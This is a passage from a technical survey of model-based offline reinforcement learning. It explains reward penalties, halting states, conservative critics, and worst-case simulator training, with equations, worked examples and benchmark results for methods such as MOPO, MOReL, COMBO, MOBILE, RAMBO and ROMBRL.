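SAMBO-RL does better than DAMO on random data and worse on data that include an expert, as one would expect from the signs, since departing from the recorded behaviour is more likely to help when that behaviour is poor. Zhou and colleagues themselves conclude that DAMO explores too little on random data. But the overall difference is less than two points, the methods also differ in other ways, and each score comes from only four training runs. Both methods do better than MOPO and worse than MOBILE, though MOBILE's score is about seven points lower in Zhou and colleagues' table, which would place it just behind DAMO.

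NeoRL is a harder test for a method that encourages departures from the recorded data, because its records are narrow and come from cautious controllers. SAMBO-RL averaged 60.4 over nine datasets, compared with MOBILE's published average of 60.7. SAMBO-RL was ahead on all six datasets from the robots Hopper and Walker2d but well behind on all three from HalfCheetah. When Luo and colleagues ran MOBILE themselves, it averaged only 51.7, so the size of any advantage depends on which MOBILE run is used.

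Ablations on one dataset from each benchmark suggest that the protection against simulator errors comes from the model term. The controller did worse with the policy term alone than with neither correction, and the drop was largest on the narrow NeoRL data. Luo and colleagues explain that the policy term encouraged exploration while nothing corrected the simulator's errors. With the model term alone, the controller ended up worse than with both terms on the random D4RL data and learned more slowly on the NeoRL data.

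The coefficients are also hard to choose offline. Luo and colleagues tuned them separately for each dataset, and the chosen values of $\lambda_p$ range from 0.01 to 2 on D4RL alone. On the random HalfCheetah data, raising $\lambda_m$ from 0 to 0.05 first improved the score and then lowered it. Finding the best value requires scores from the real system, as it did for the temperature in the Doom experiment.

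## Lowering rewards and values where the simulator may be wrong

SAMBO-RL lowers the simulated reward where a classifier finds the simulator's predictions unrealistic. This is a form of conservatism, which means deliberately assigning poorly covered states and actions a lower value than estimated. A conservative controller may give up some real rewards to avoid pursuing ones that exist only in the simulator. Four methods published between 2020 and 2023 introduced the main forms. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the reward, MOReL ends a simulated run once the simulator's predictions become uncertain, COMBO lowers value estimates on simulated data, and MOBILE lowers them where an ensemble of simulators disagrees about future reward.

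### MOPO and its guarantee

Yu and colleagues train the controller on the reward

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where $\hat r$ is the simulated reward, $u$ estimates the simulator's error at that pair, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The guarantee starts from the exact form of the simulation lemma, rearranged to give the real return:

$$J_T(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi_{\hat T}}\left[r(s,a) - \gamma\Delta(s,a)\right].$$

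The average is over simulated visits, which the engineer can sample. Only $\Delta$, the simulator's one-step error in units of return, is unknown. The key premise is that the penalty is at least as large as this error at every state-action pair, that is, $\lambda u(s,a) \ge \gamma|\Delta(s,a)|$. The penalised return $\tilde J$ is then a lower bound on the real one:

$$J_T(\pi) \ge \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi_{\hat T}}\left[r - \lambda u\right] = \tilde J(\pi).$$

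Let $\hat\pi$ be the controller with the highest penalised return, $\pi'$ any other controller, and $\epsilon_u(\pi') = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi'}_{\hat T}}[u]$ the total uncertainty along the simulated runs of $\pi'$. Then

$$J_T(\hat\pi) \ge \tilde J(\hat\pi) \ge \tilde J(\pi') = J_{\hat T}(\pi') - \lambda\epsilon_u(\pi') \ge J_T(\pi') - 2\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi').$$

The first step uses the lower bound, and the second holds because $\hat\pi$ has the highest penalized return. The factor of 2 arises because the penalty is subtracted from the return of $\pi'$ in the simulator, and the simulator may also have underestimated that return by up to the same amount.

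Unlike Ross and Bagnell's bound, this one has no coefficient for the trained controller, because the penalty already covers any error that controller might exploit. The only remaining error term is the simulator's uncertainty in the situations the comparison controller reaches. This should be small for the behaviour policy, which produced the data, so the trained controller should do at least about as well as that policy.

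The premise is demanding. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount of 0.99, a simulator that puts 1% of the probability on the wrong next states for some state-action pair can be wrong about the return by 1. A safe penalty for that pair is 0.99, nearly the maximum reward for one step. Conference reviewers of Yu and colleagues' paper also said the bound is loose.

In practice, Yu and colleagues use a different $u$. They train seven networks, each of which predicts a mean and a spread for the next state, and use the largest of the seven spreads as $u$. They concede that this choice has no theoretical guarantee. The spread can be small even where data are missing. They choose $\lambda$ by trial instead of deriving it.

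The rest of the algorithm follows MBPO. Rollouts start at recorded states and are short, usually one or five steps. The stored transitions include the lowered reward. The controller trains on batches that are 95% simulated and 5% recorded.

### How the size of the penalty changes the choice

Suppose a task lasts one step and offers two actions. The simulator predicts a reward of 5 for a familiar action and 8 for an unfamiliar one.

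| Action | Simulated reward | Uncertainty $u$ | Penalised reward, $\lambda = 1$ | Penalised reward, $\lambda = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 5 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| Unfamiliar | 8 | 2 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

The choice switches from the unfamiliar action to the familiar one when $\lambda$ passes about 1.6. If the unfamiliar action really earns 7, the smaller penalty leads to the right choice and the larger one gives up 2 units of reward. If it really earns 3, only the larger penalty leads to the right choice, even though the simulator's error of 5 exceeds that penalty of 4, which violates the premise. We cannot tell from the simulated numbers which case applies.

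### MOPO's original tests

On twelve D4RL datasets, MOPO averaged 36.7 on the scale where 100 is an expert's score. MBPO, which MOPO extends by adding a penalty, averaged 23.5, and the best method without a simulator averaged 30.0. (The average of 67.8 quoted earlier for MOPO comes from a later comparison, probably with newer datasets and other settings.) On Hopper data that mixed an expert with a mediocre controller, MOPO scored only 23.7, while MBPO scored 56.0 and plain imitation of the data scored 111.9.

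Yu and colleagues also built two tasks that need behaviour absent from the data. In the first, the recordings show HalfCheetah learning to run, and new rewards favour jumping as high as possible while running. In the second, the recordings show Ant, a four-legged robot, learning to run straight ahead, and new rewards favour running at an angle of 30 degrees. MOPO averaged 4,017 on the jumping task, while the best recorded run would have earned 1,809. On the angle task it averaged 2,531, against 2,312 for the best recorded run.

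When the required angle was 45 degrees, MOPO averaged 2,571, below the best recorded run's 3,169. The gap widened at 60 degrees (841 against 1,954) and again at 90 degrees (−503 against 839). Yu and colleagues conclude that MOPO can't generalise when a task requires states completely outside the data.

They also varied the penalty. On the jumping task, the average return without a penalty was −981, and returns differed enormously between training runs. The average was 3,577 with a penalty on ensemble disagreement and 4,017 with the usual penalty on spread. Because the "real" robot was a simulation, they could also use the true prediction error as the penalty, which gave 3,819. On ordinary HalfCheetah data from a controller's training history, returns were about 6,400 with or without the penalty. The penalty therefore mattered more on the jumping task, where the controller had to leave the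 data.

### MOReL's halting state

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, divide state-action pairs into known and unknown. They train four networks and measure the largest distance between any two of their predictions:

$$\text{disc}(s,a) = \max_{i,j}\left\|f_i(s,a) - f_j(s,a)\right\|.$$

If this distance exceeds a threshold, the pair counts as unknown, and the simulated run moves to an artificial state called HALT. It stays there permanently and receives a reward of $-\kappa$ at every step. At known pairs, the simulator and the reward are unchanged. Any standard method can then train the controller in the modified simulator.

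The guarantee resembles MOPO's. If the simulator's predictions are accurate at all known pairs, the return in the modified simulator can't be much higher than the real one. The cost falls on good controllers that enter unknown pairs, and it depends on how soon they do so. With rewards between −1 and 1, their return can drop by up to

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\tau}\right],$$

where $\tau$ is the step at which the controller first reaches an unknown pair. With a discount of 0.99, this is about 73 if the controller gets there after 100 steps, but only 1.3 after 500. Kidambi and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, no offline method can lose much less from gaps in the data.

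MOReL ends the run at an uncertain step, which treats brief uncertainty much more severely than MOPO's penalty does. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 0.5 per step where it is, for a discounted total of 50 with a discount factor of 0.99. Beyond a doorway it could earn 1 per step, but the step through the doorway is uncertain. If MOPO subtracts 4 for that step, the run is still worth 96, so the controller goes through. Under MOReL, that step would end the run, so the controller stays put. If the simulator is badly wrong about the doorway, staying put is safer.

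Kidambi and colleagues tested MOReL on 20 datasets of their own from four simulated robots, and it had the best average return on 12. Without the halting state, it learned well at first, but on three of the robots its real performance could fall quickly after a few hundred updates, which suggests model exploitation. With the halting state, performance rose steadily, and the return in the modified simulator never went far above the real return. Performance still depended heavily on the quality of the data, and Hopper's return was 3,642 with data from a partly trained controller but 2,354 with data from an untrained one.

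### COMBO's lower values on simulated data

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *COMBO*, do without an error estimate. They change the critic's training so that it lowers values on simulated pairs and raises them on recorded ones:

$$\min_Q\ \beta\left(\mathbb{E}_{\rho}[Q] - \mathbb{E}_{d^D}[Q]\right) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{d_f}\left[(Q - y)^2\right].$$

Here $\rho$ is the distribution of pairs in the controller's rollouts, $y = r + \gamma Q(s',a')$ is the usual bootstrapped target, and $d_f$ is a mixture with a fraction $f$ of recorded data and the rest simulated. If the critic stores a separate value for each pair, setting the derivative to zero gives

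$$Q(s,a) = y(s,a) - \beta\,\frac{\rho(s,a) - d^D(s,a)}{d_f(s,a)}.$$

Suppose $f$ is 0.5 and the mixture's simulated part also follows $\rho$. A pair four times as common in the rollouts as in the record loses $1.2\beta$, one that never occurs in the record loses $2\beta$, and one four times as common in the record as in the rollouts gains $1.2\beta$. Because the adjustment depends only on how often each pair occurs, COMBO penalises a pair outside the record even if the simulator predicts its outcome perfectly. It also does not adjust a pair that is equally common in both, even if the simulator is wrong there.

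Yu, Kumar and colleagues proved that with a large enough $\beta$ the critic's average value at the start of a run is no higher than the true value. They chose $\beta$ and $f$ without testing any controller in the real environment, by trying a few settings and keeping the one where the critic's values for simulated pairs were lowest relative to those for recorded pairs. They note that earlier work commonly used real runs to choose such settings, which defeats the purpose of offline training.

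COMBO averaged 66.8 on the twelve D4RL datasets and scored highest on nine of them among methods other than plain imitation. Yu, Kumar and colleagues also repeated the jumping and angle tasks and added one in which a robot arm had to close a door, using data in which the reward was for opening it. The table includes CQL (conservative Q-learning), which adjusts values in a similar way but doesn't use a simulator.

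| Task | Average recorded run | CQL | MOPO | MOReL | COMBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah jumping | −1,023 | 741 | 4,017 | 3,229 | 5,309 |
| Ant at 30 degrees | 867 | 2,473 | 2,531 | 2,660 | 2,777 |
| Closing the door | 5% | 36.7% | 65.8% | 42.9% | 98.3% |

Using a simulator clearly helped on the jumping and door tasks, where all three methods that did so beat CQL. On the angle task, all four methods performed similarly.

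### MOBILE's penalty on disagreement about value

Two simulators can predict very different next states that are equally good for the controller. The simulation lemma counts no error in that case, but MOReL may still end the run. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Bellman Inconsistency for Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, measure disagreement after the critic has valued the next states. Each simulator $\hat T_i$ in the ensemble gives its own target,

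$$y_i(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat T_i,\ a'\sim\pi}\left[Q(s',a')\right],$$

and MOBILE trains the critic towards the ordinary target minus $\beta$ times the standard deviation of the $y_i$.

Suppose five simulators predict positions for the tip of a robot arm ranging from 20 to 60 millimetres, and the critic gives all five positions a value of 8. With a reward of 1 and a discount of 0.9, every target is 8.2, so there is no penalty. Now suppose the predictions for a walking robot differ by only a millimetre, but in one of them the robot loses its footing. If the critic gives that state a value of 0 and the other four a value of 8, the standard deviation of the targets is 2.9, so the penalty is $2.9\beta$.

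Sun and colleagues found that this measure was much closer to the critic's true one-step error than the other measures they tested. But it depends on the critic, so if the critic wrongly gives a dangerous state the same value as a safe one, the targets match and the penalty disappears.

### Comparisons in 2025 and 2026

MOBILE still scored about as well as DAMO in Zhou and colleagues' 2025 comparison. MOPO has become a baseline for newer work. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) says MOPO often fails to reach expert-level performance, even when some of the data come from an expert. In *VIPO*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that heuristic error estimates can be unreliable, and they use feedback from value estimates to improve the simulator itself.

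Recent papers still use the ideas behind the early methods. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats MOReL's modified simulator, MOPO's penalty and COMBO's critic update as parts that one program can combine. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a new kind of simulator but ends uncertain runs much as MOReL does, except that the reward after the end is zero instead of a large negative number.

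### Ensembles that agree and are wrong

MOReL and MOBILE both rely on disagreement within an ensemble, but the ensemble's members can all make the same error. For example, suppose we fit several straight lines to $x^2$, each on its own resample of 1,000 points between 0 and 1. At $x = 2$, their predictions typically differ by about 0.02, although all of them are too low by about 2.17. A penalty based on this disagreement would need a $\lambda$ of about 100 to cover the error. More data from the same interval would bring the lines closer together without making them more accurate there.

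Neural networks are more flexible than lines and usually disagree more where they have no data. But training a controller with a penalty for disagreement favors state-action pairs where the simulated reward is high and the networks agree, including pairs where they all make the same mistake.

In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) tested how well several uncertainty measures track the simulator's true error. They first trained simulators on one D4RL dataset and tested them on data from other controllers. They then trained controllers without a penalty, picked the five whose returns the simulator overestimated most, and replayed every simulated state and action in the real environment to get the true next state.

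The best measure overall was the ensemble standard deviation, which combines the networks' disagreement with their predicted spreads. On HalfCheetah, its rank correlation with the true error was 0.82 on other controllers' data but only 0.61 on the exploitative rollouts. On Hopper, it was 0.79 in both tests. MOPO's and MOReL's measures did slightly worse, and two others had almost no correlation with the error on HalfCheetah. With a correlation of 0.61, many errors still get small penalties. These results may be too favourable, because the controllers were never trained against a penalty, so training did not steer them towards errors that the penalty misses.

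Yu, Kumar and colleagues found that MOPO's measure predicted the true error poorly on the jumping and angle tasks. Yet MOPO performed well on both, and on the jumping task it did as well with this measure as with the true error. A penalty can evidently work without matching the error closely, as long as it makes the worst controllers look worse than the good ones. (Penalties may also help for a reason unrelated to the simulator's errors, which the section on short simulated runs takes up.)

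### The choice of measure and penalty

A method's settings can matter more than the choice of method. Lu and colleagues kept MOPO's basic algorithm and searched over the uncertainty measure, the size of the penalty, the length of the rollouts and the number of networks. The best settings for each dataset averaged 65.2 on D4RL, compared with 34.2 for their own run of the original MOPO. The tuned score is about the same as MOReL's published 64.4, even though MOReL's score came from a later version of D4RL with better data.

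The best values of $\lambda$ ranged from 0.21 to 39, but they aren't directly comparable because the measures differ in scale. The best rollout lengths ranged from 5 to 47 steps. On the Hopper data with an expert, the search kept MOPO's own measure and raised the score from 24.9 to 105.8. It used a $\lambda$ of 39 and rollouts of 43 steps, whereas MOPO had originally used a $\lambda$ of 1 and rollouts of 5 steps. MOPO's failure to match the expert on this dataset therefore had more to do with its settings than with the idea of a penalty.

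Long rollouts worked because errors came in spikes instead of building up steadily. The simulated robot could return to realistic states after a spike, and a large penalty on the spikes was enough.

The search appears to have used scores from the real environment, which an engineer working offline doesn't have. Lu and colleagues therefore also tried a single setting for all datasets, with rollouts of 20 steps and a rule that adjusted $\lambda$ during training. This averaged 49.0, 43% better than the original MOPO but well below the search's 65.2. The gap roughly measures how much tuning on the real environment raised the score.

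### Good actions that a penalty rules out

A penalty applies to actions whose outcomes the engineer can't verify, and some of those actions are good. Kidambi and colleagues acknowledge that MOReL may mark a state-action pair as unknown even where the simulator is accurate. In the two-action example, a $\lambda$ of 2 rules out the better action if its real reward is 7.

Some of this loss is unavoidable, because the recorded data can fit a reward of 7 for the action as well as a reward of 3. Kidambi and colleagues suggest reducing the loss with larger datasets and with model structures, such as those based on physics, that justify predictions further from the data.

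The other reply is that penalties needn't keep the controller close to the data. Lu and colleagues tested how well the measures pick out the 10% of simulated steps with the largest errors. Given one of these steps and one from the rest, the better measures assign the first a higher penalty about 90% of the time. When the test uses the 10% of steps furthest from the recorded data instead, the figure is 76% to 79%. So the penalties follow the simulator's errors more closely than distance from the data, and a controller can go to unfamiliar places that the simulator predicts well. The results on the jumping task support this. But a low penalty far from the data may be a mistake, and the engineer can't tell without real tests.

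An alternative to penalising the reward is to train the simulator itself to be pessimistic against an adversary, as the next section explains.

### HaWMPO and simulators that generate video

Robot simulators increasingly generate video, and their errors include objects that drift, deform or vanish. *HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies a reward penalty in such a simulator. The controller is a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. The simulator generates the next eight frames from five earlier frames and the next eight actions. A separate reward model is used to classify whether the frames show a completed task, so when the video is wrong, the controller can be rewarded for a success that would never happen.

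Chen, Liu and colleagues train another network to score how unreliable each eight-frame chunk is. For its training targets, they run the simulator on recorded actions and compare the generated frames with the recorded ones on image features, depth and motion. They add a fourth signal, a general image-quality score that needs no comparison. After rescaling all four to lie between 0 and 1, they average them and subtract the result from 1. The trained network estimates this number, $H$, from the generated frames, the actions, the current image and the first image of the rollout. It no longer needs the recorded outcome, so it can score new rollouts. The controller then trains on

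$$\hat R = (1 - \alpha H)\,R,$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

With $\alpha = 0.3$, a successful chunk with $H = 0.1$ earns 0.97 and one with $H = 0.6$ earns 0.82. A failure earns zero regardless of $H$, so the penalty reduces the reward for false successes but doesn't help when a faulty video makes a good action look like a failure.

The training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), normalizes each rollout's reward by subtracting its group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If all rollouts in a group succeed equally, their rewards differ only through $H$, and the division cancels $\alpha$. The controller there learns to prefer reliable-looking videos just as strongly with a small $\alpha$ as with a large one.

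Chen, Liu and colleagues tested the method on three groups of LIBERO tasks. The starting controller was trained on one demonstration per task. WMPO and WoVR are earlier methods that also train in a video simulator. The version of WoVR used here omits the step that updates the simulator as the controller changes, so it is the same procedure as HaWMPO without the penalty.

| Success rate | Starting controller | WMPO | WoVR, simulator fixed | HaWMPO |
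|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial tasks | 61.5% | 67.8% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Goal tasks | 48.2% | 54.6% | 64.0% | 61.6% |
| Object tasks | 36.3% | 48.0% | 49.6% | 52.2% |
| Average | 48.7% | 56.8% | 60.9% | 63.7% |

Training in the simulator without the penalty accounts for most of the 15-point gain over the starting controller. The penalty adds 2.8 points on average, nearly all from the Spatial tasks, and lowers the score on the Goal tasks. These results use $\alpha = 0.3$. Raising it to 1 brought the Goal score to 66.2%, so here too the best $\alpha$ depends on the task, and finding it required scores from the target environment.

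In tests on a real G1 robot, which had to put a tissue in a box and headphones on a stand, HaWMPO succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, WoVR in 29 and the starting controller in 27. Chance could easily explain the three-trial difference between HaWMPO and WoVR, and Chen, Liu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

They also checked the unreliability scores against human judgement on 50 chunks, 18 of which people had marked as faulty. A faulty chunk got a higher score than a sound one about 94% of the time. With a score based on image quality alone, this happened only 31% of the time, which is worse than guessing, so a sharp picture does not indicate a correct prediction. Image quality still makes up a quarter of the training target.

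Chen, Liu and colleagues list three limitations. Their hand-picked signals may miss some kinds of error, the tasks are mostly short, and the scoring network is trained separately from the simulator, which may limit how well the system adapts during training. The scoring network is also open to covariate shift, because it is trained on videos of recorded actions and then used to score videos of the new controller's actions. The check on 50 chunks compared generated frames with recorded outcomes, so it didn't test the network on the new controller's actions.

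## Training against the worst plausible simulator

A fixed recording rarely singles out one simulator. Many simulators fit it about equally well, and they disagree mostly about states and actions that it covers thinly. Ordinary training uses the best fit and ignores the rest. Worst-case training keeps the whole set $\mathcal{M}_D$ of simulators consistent with the data and looks for the controller whose lowest return over that set is highest:

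$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi\ \min_{\hat T\in\mathcal{M}_D} J_{\hat T}(\pi).$$

Reward penalties such as MOPO's are a softer form of the same idea, because they leave the simulator's predictions alone.

### Two actions and three simulators

Suppose a delivery robot can take a long corridor or a shortcut through a doorway, and all the recorded runs used the corridor. Besides the best-fit simulator, two others also fit these runs. The "slippery" one has more wheel slip than the best fit, which lowers the return by 1 unit on either route. The "blocked" one matches the best fit throughout the corridor but predicts that the robot gets stuck in the doorway.

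| Action | Best fit | Slippery | Blocked | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Short cut | 9 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

A controller trained only in the best-fitting simulator takes the short cut. If it must always take the same action, worst-case training leads to the corridor, whose lowest expected return is 5, compared with 1 for the short cut. Mixing the two actions raises the worst-case return slightly. If the controller takes the short cut with probability $p$, its expected return is $5 + 3p$ in the slippery simulator and $6 - 5p$ in the blocked one. The lower of these is highest at $p = 1/8$, where both are 5.375.

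More corridor data would show how much the wheels slip and could rule out the slippery simulator. The corridor's worst case would then be 6, and the controller would never take the short cut. But no amount of corridor data can rule out the blocked simulator, which differs from the best fit only in the doorway.

### Uehara and Sun's guarantee

Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, proved that this objective works even if the data cover only part of the system. They start from a class $\mathcal{M}$ of candidate simulators and keep those whose average log-likelihood on the $n$ recorded transitions is close to the best:

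$$\mathcal{M}_D = \left\{\hat T\in\mathcal{M} : L_n(\hat T) \ge \max_{T'\in\mathcal{M}} L_n(T') - \zeta\right\}, \qquad \zeta = \frac{c_1\ln(c_2|\mathcal{M}|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $L_n$ is the average log-likelihood, $|\mathcal{M}|$ the number of candidates, $\delta$ the accepted probability that the guarantee fails, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. Since $\zeta$ shrinks as $1/n$, a simulator stays in the set as long as its total log-likelihood is within a fixed amount of the best. With both constants set to 1, three candidates and $\delta = 0.05$, that amount is about 4.1. If the slippery simulator's log-likelihood is lower than the best by an average of 0.001 per transition, it drops out of the set after roughly 4,100 transitions.

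The proof requires the class to contain the real transition function $T$. The threshold is then wide enough that $T$ itself belongs to $\mathcal{M}_D$ with high probability. Let $\underline{J}(\pi)$ be the lowest return of a controller over the set. Since $T$ is in the set, $\underline{J}(\pi) \le J_T(\pi)$ for every controller, so the worst case never overestimates. For any other controller $\pi'$,

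$$J_T(\pi') - J_T(\hat\pi) \le J_T(\pi') - \underline{J}(\hat\pi) \le J_T(\pi') - \underline{J}(\pi').$$

These are the same steps as in MOPO's guarantee, with the worst-case return in place of the penalised one. All that remains is the amount by which the worst simulator underestimates $\pi'$. By the simulation lemma, this depends on that simulator's errors along the real visits of $\pi'$. Its average error on the recording is small, because it would otherwise have left the set. A coverage coefficient relates the two:

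$$C_{\pi'} = \sup_{T'\in\mathcal{M}} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi'}_T}\left[\mathrm{TV}(T',T)^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}_{d^D}\left[\mathrm{TV}(T',T)^2\right]},$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is half the L1 distance. With rewards between 0 and 1 and probability at least $1-\delta$, the guarantee for every $\pi'$ at once is

$$J_T(\pi') - J_T(\hat\pi) \le \frac{c_3}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\pi'}\ln(c_2|\mathcal{M}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

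The data therefore need to cover only one good controller. They don't have to cover the trained controller, because a controller gains nothing from an error that only some of the plausible simulators share. MOPO's guarantee doesn't require that coverage either, but it does require a valid error estimate at every state-action pair, whereas this one requires only a good average fit to the recording.

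Suppose the discount is 0.9, there are 1,000 candidates, $\delta$ is 0.05, $C_{\pi'}$ is 4 and the constants are 1. With a million transitions, the loss is at most 0.63 out of a possible return of 10. With 10,000 transitions, the bound is 6.3. For the robot, the guarantee covers comparisons with controllers that use the corridor, but not with those that take the short cut. $C_{\pi'}$ is infinite for the short cut because the blocked simulator may be wrong there without making any error on the recording.

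$C_{\pi'}$ is at most the largest density ratio and can be much smaller. In a class of quadratics, for example, a model that is wrong outside the recorded inputs is also wrong on them, so the coefficient is finite even when the density ratio is infinite.

In *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) dispute the proof for the likelihood-based set, calling two of its lemmas incorrect. In their criticism, they don't mention Uehara and Sun's other version, which defines the set by total variation distance from the best fit and has the same guarantee. They prove their own bound for a set based on Kullback-Leibler divergence, but it shrinks more slowly as data increases, so halving it can take 16 times as much data instead of four. Their formula for the size of the set also assumes many recorded transitions from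 each exact state-action pair, which aren't available when states are continuous.

If no candidate matches the real system, the argument fails at its first step, because the set no longer contains the real system. Every simulator in the set may then overestimate the same controller. For example, the straight lines that best fit the parabola from 0 to 1 are all about 2.17 too low at $x = 2$. If high values are dangerous, even the worst of these lines is far too optimistic. More data makes this worse, because the set shrinks around the best-fitting line, which is still wrong. We can repair the proof by adding the error of the closest simulator in the set, but that error is measured where $\hat\pi$ visits, so it again matters how well the data cover those visits. A larger class avoids the problem but leaves more plausible simulators and makes the controller more cautious.

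### RAMBO

Uehara and Sun's result came without a practical way to find the worst simulator among neural networks. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, approximated it by training the simulator against the controller. The simulator, with parameters $\phi$, minimises

$$\lambda\,J_{\hat T_\phi}(\pi) - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim D}\left[\log\hat T_\phi(s',r\mid s,a)\right].$$

The second term is ordinary maximum likelihood, and the first lowers the controller's simulated return. The gradient of that return is

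$$\nabla_\phi J_{\hat T_\phi}(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a)\right)\nabla_\phi\log\hat T_\phi(s',r\mid s,a)\right],$$

where the average is over the controller's visits in the simulator and the simulated outcomes. Actor-critic methods improve a controller with nearly the same formula, except that it there changes the probabilities of actions instead of next states. Say the critic puts a pair at 8.2 and $\gamma$ is 0.9. A simulated step that earns 1 and leads to a state worth 10 has a value of 10, which is 1.8 above the critic's estimate, so the update makes that outcome less likely. An outcome worth 5.5 becomes more likely.

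The likelihood term limits this where there are data. Suppose a recorded pair leads to an outcome worth 10 in 90% of cases and to one worth 0 otherwise, $\lambda$ is 0.01, and both terms give the pair equal weight. The loss is then lowest when the simulator gives the good outcome a probability of 89%. At an unrecorded pair, there are no data to counteract the first term, so the predicted probability of the good outcome can fall towards zero. How far it falls depends on how long training lasts and how the network generalises.

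RAMBO first fits an ensemble of simulators in the ordinary way. Then, in each of 2,000 rounds, it runs short rollouts from recorded states, makes 1,000 updates to the controller and critic using half recorded and half simulated data, and makes 1,000 updates to the simulators. In theory, $\lambda$ should adjust to keep the simulators within the plausible set, but Rigter and colleagues fixed it at 0.0003 or zero, so the guarantee doesn't carry over to the algorithm.

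RAMBO averaged 68.9 on the twelve D4RL datasets from walking and running robots, compared with 64.4 for MOReL and 64.1 for COMBO. Without the adversarial term, the average was 57.9. Rigter and colleagues chose the best of three settings for each dataset by its score in the real environment, and for four of the twelve the best setting had $\lambda = 0$. When they chose the settings offline, from the size and stability of the critic's values, the average fell to 65.5.

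On six maze datasets, RAMBO scored an average of 11, while the best method without a simulator averaged 63. Rigter and colleagues suggest that controllers trained in simulators may be too aggressive in mazes and run into walls. If so, the adversarial training didn't make the simulators pessimistic enough about walls.

### Better control of the pessimism

Qiao and colleagues found RAMBO's $\lambda$ very hard to set. On one HalfCheetah dataset, raising it from 0 to 0.005 made no clear difference to the critic's values, but at 0.05 the values diverged to huge negative numbers. These results seem somewhat at odds with the 11 points that RAMBO lost without its adversarial term, although they concern critic values on one dataset, whereas the 11-point loss concerns scores on twelve.

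Their own method, ROMI, controls the pessimism through a distance $\xi$. For each recorded transition, it samples states within $\xi$ of the recorded next state and uses the lowest value among them as the target for the simulator's prediction. If the arm's tip really moved to 42 millimetres and $\xi$ is 1, the target is the lowest value of any sampled state between 41 and 43. Qiao and colleagues derive this from a set of simulators within a given Wasserstein distance of the best fit, where Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Such a set would also allow a small chance of a large jump, which sampling only within $\xi$ leaves out. But training stayed stable for every $\xi$ they tried from 0.01 to 10.

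ROMI averaged 79.5 on the twelve D4RL datasets, compared with 67.0 for RAMBO and 71.5 for MOBILE. But MOBILE was trained for only a third of its usual steps, and its published average is about 80. On NeoRL, ROMI averaged 52.5, RAMBO 42.5, and CQL, which uses no simulator, 51.8.

In *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2026) use an ensemble of learned simulators as the plausible set. Each value update uses the member that gives the lowest target, and an added term keeps successive controllers similar. They prove that the exact version of the method converges to the controller with the best worst-case performance. On twelve HalfCheetah and Hopper datasets, some of which are not among the twelve usually tested, the method averaged 87.6, compared with 75.3 for RAMBO and 89.0 for PMDB, an earlier method.

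Choosing the worst member separately at each step can be more pessimistic than any single simulator. Suppose a route passes through two doors, and each of two simulators predicts a loss of 5 at a different door. Each simulator predicts a total loss of 5, but taking the worse prediction at each door gives a total loss of 10. Lin and colleagues warn that sets built separately for each state-action pair can be overly conservative. The method can also be too optimistic, because an ensemble whose members share a mistake doesn't contain the real system.

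### Robustness to a system that changes

Distributionally robust reinforcement learning uses the same max-min formula for a different problem, dynamics shift, in which the system itself changes after the recording, for example because friction increases or a motor weakens. In *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins*, Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar (2026) train controllers to imitate an expert using data from one nominal system. They protect the controllers against every system whose transition distribution at each state-action pair is within total variation distance $\varepsilon'$ of the nominal one.

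This set is equally wide everywhere, and its width reflects how much change the engineer expects, so more data don't shrink it. But the set of plausible simulators is narrow where data are dense, and a full recording would reduce it to the real system. An engineer who faces both problems has to guard against changes around every plausible simulator. The recording then also needs to cover what a good controller would do in the changed systems.

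Agrawal and colleagues prove that such changes shift a controller's visitation distribution by at most $\gamma\varepsilon'/(1-\gamma)$ in total variation. With $\varepsilon' = 0.05$, this bound is 0.45 at a discount of 0.9. At a discount of 0.99 it is 4.95, which is uninformative because total variation distance can't exceed 1.

The strongest recent result for worst-case training comes largely from addressing this second problem. RAMBO treats the simulator as fixed during each controller update. ROMBRL, developed by Chen, Xu and colleagues, instead works out how the worst simulator would respond, and it adjusts $\lambda$ to keep that simulator within the plausible set. In an ablation on one dataset, anticipating the simulator's response helped only slightly on its own, and most of the gain came from also adjusting $\lambda$.

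The controllers were tested on nine D4RL datasets, with and without added noise with a standard deviation of 5% of each state change. They were also tested on three tracking tasks on a simulated tokamak, again with noise.

| Method | D4RL score, no noise | D4RL score, noise | Tokamak tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROMBRL | 92.8 | 93.4 | 47.1 |
| MOBILE | 95.9 | 85.3 | 155.5 |
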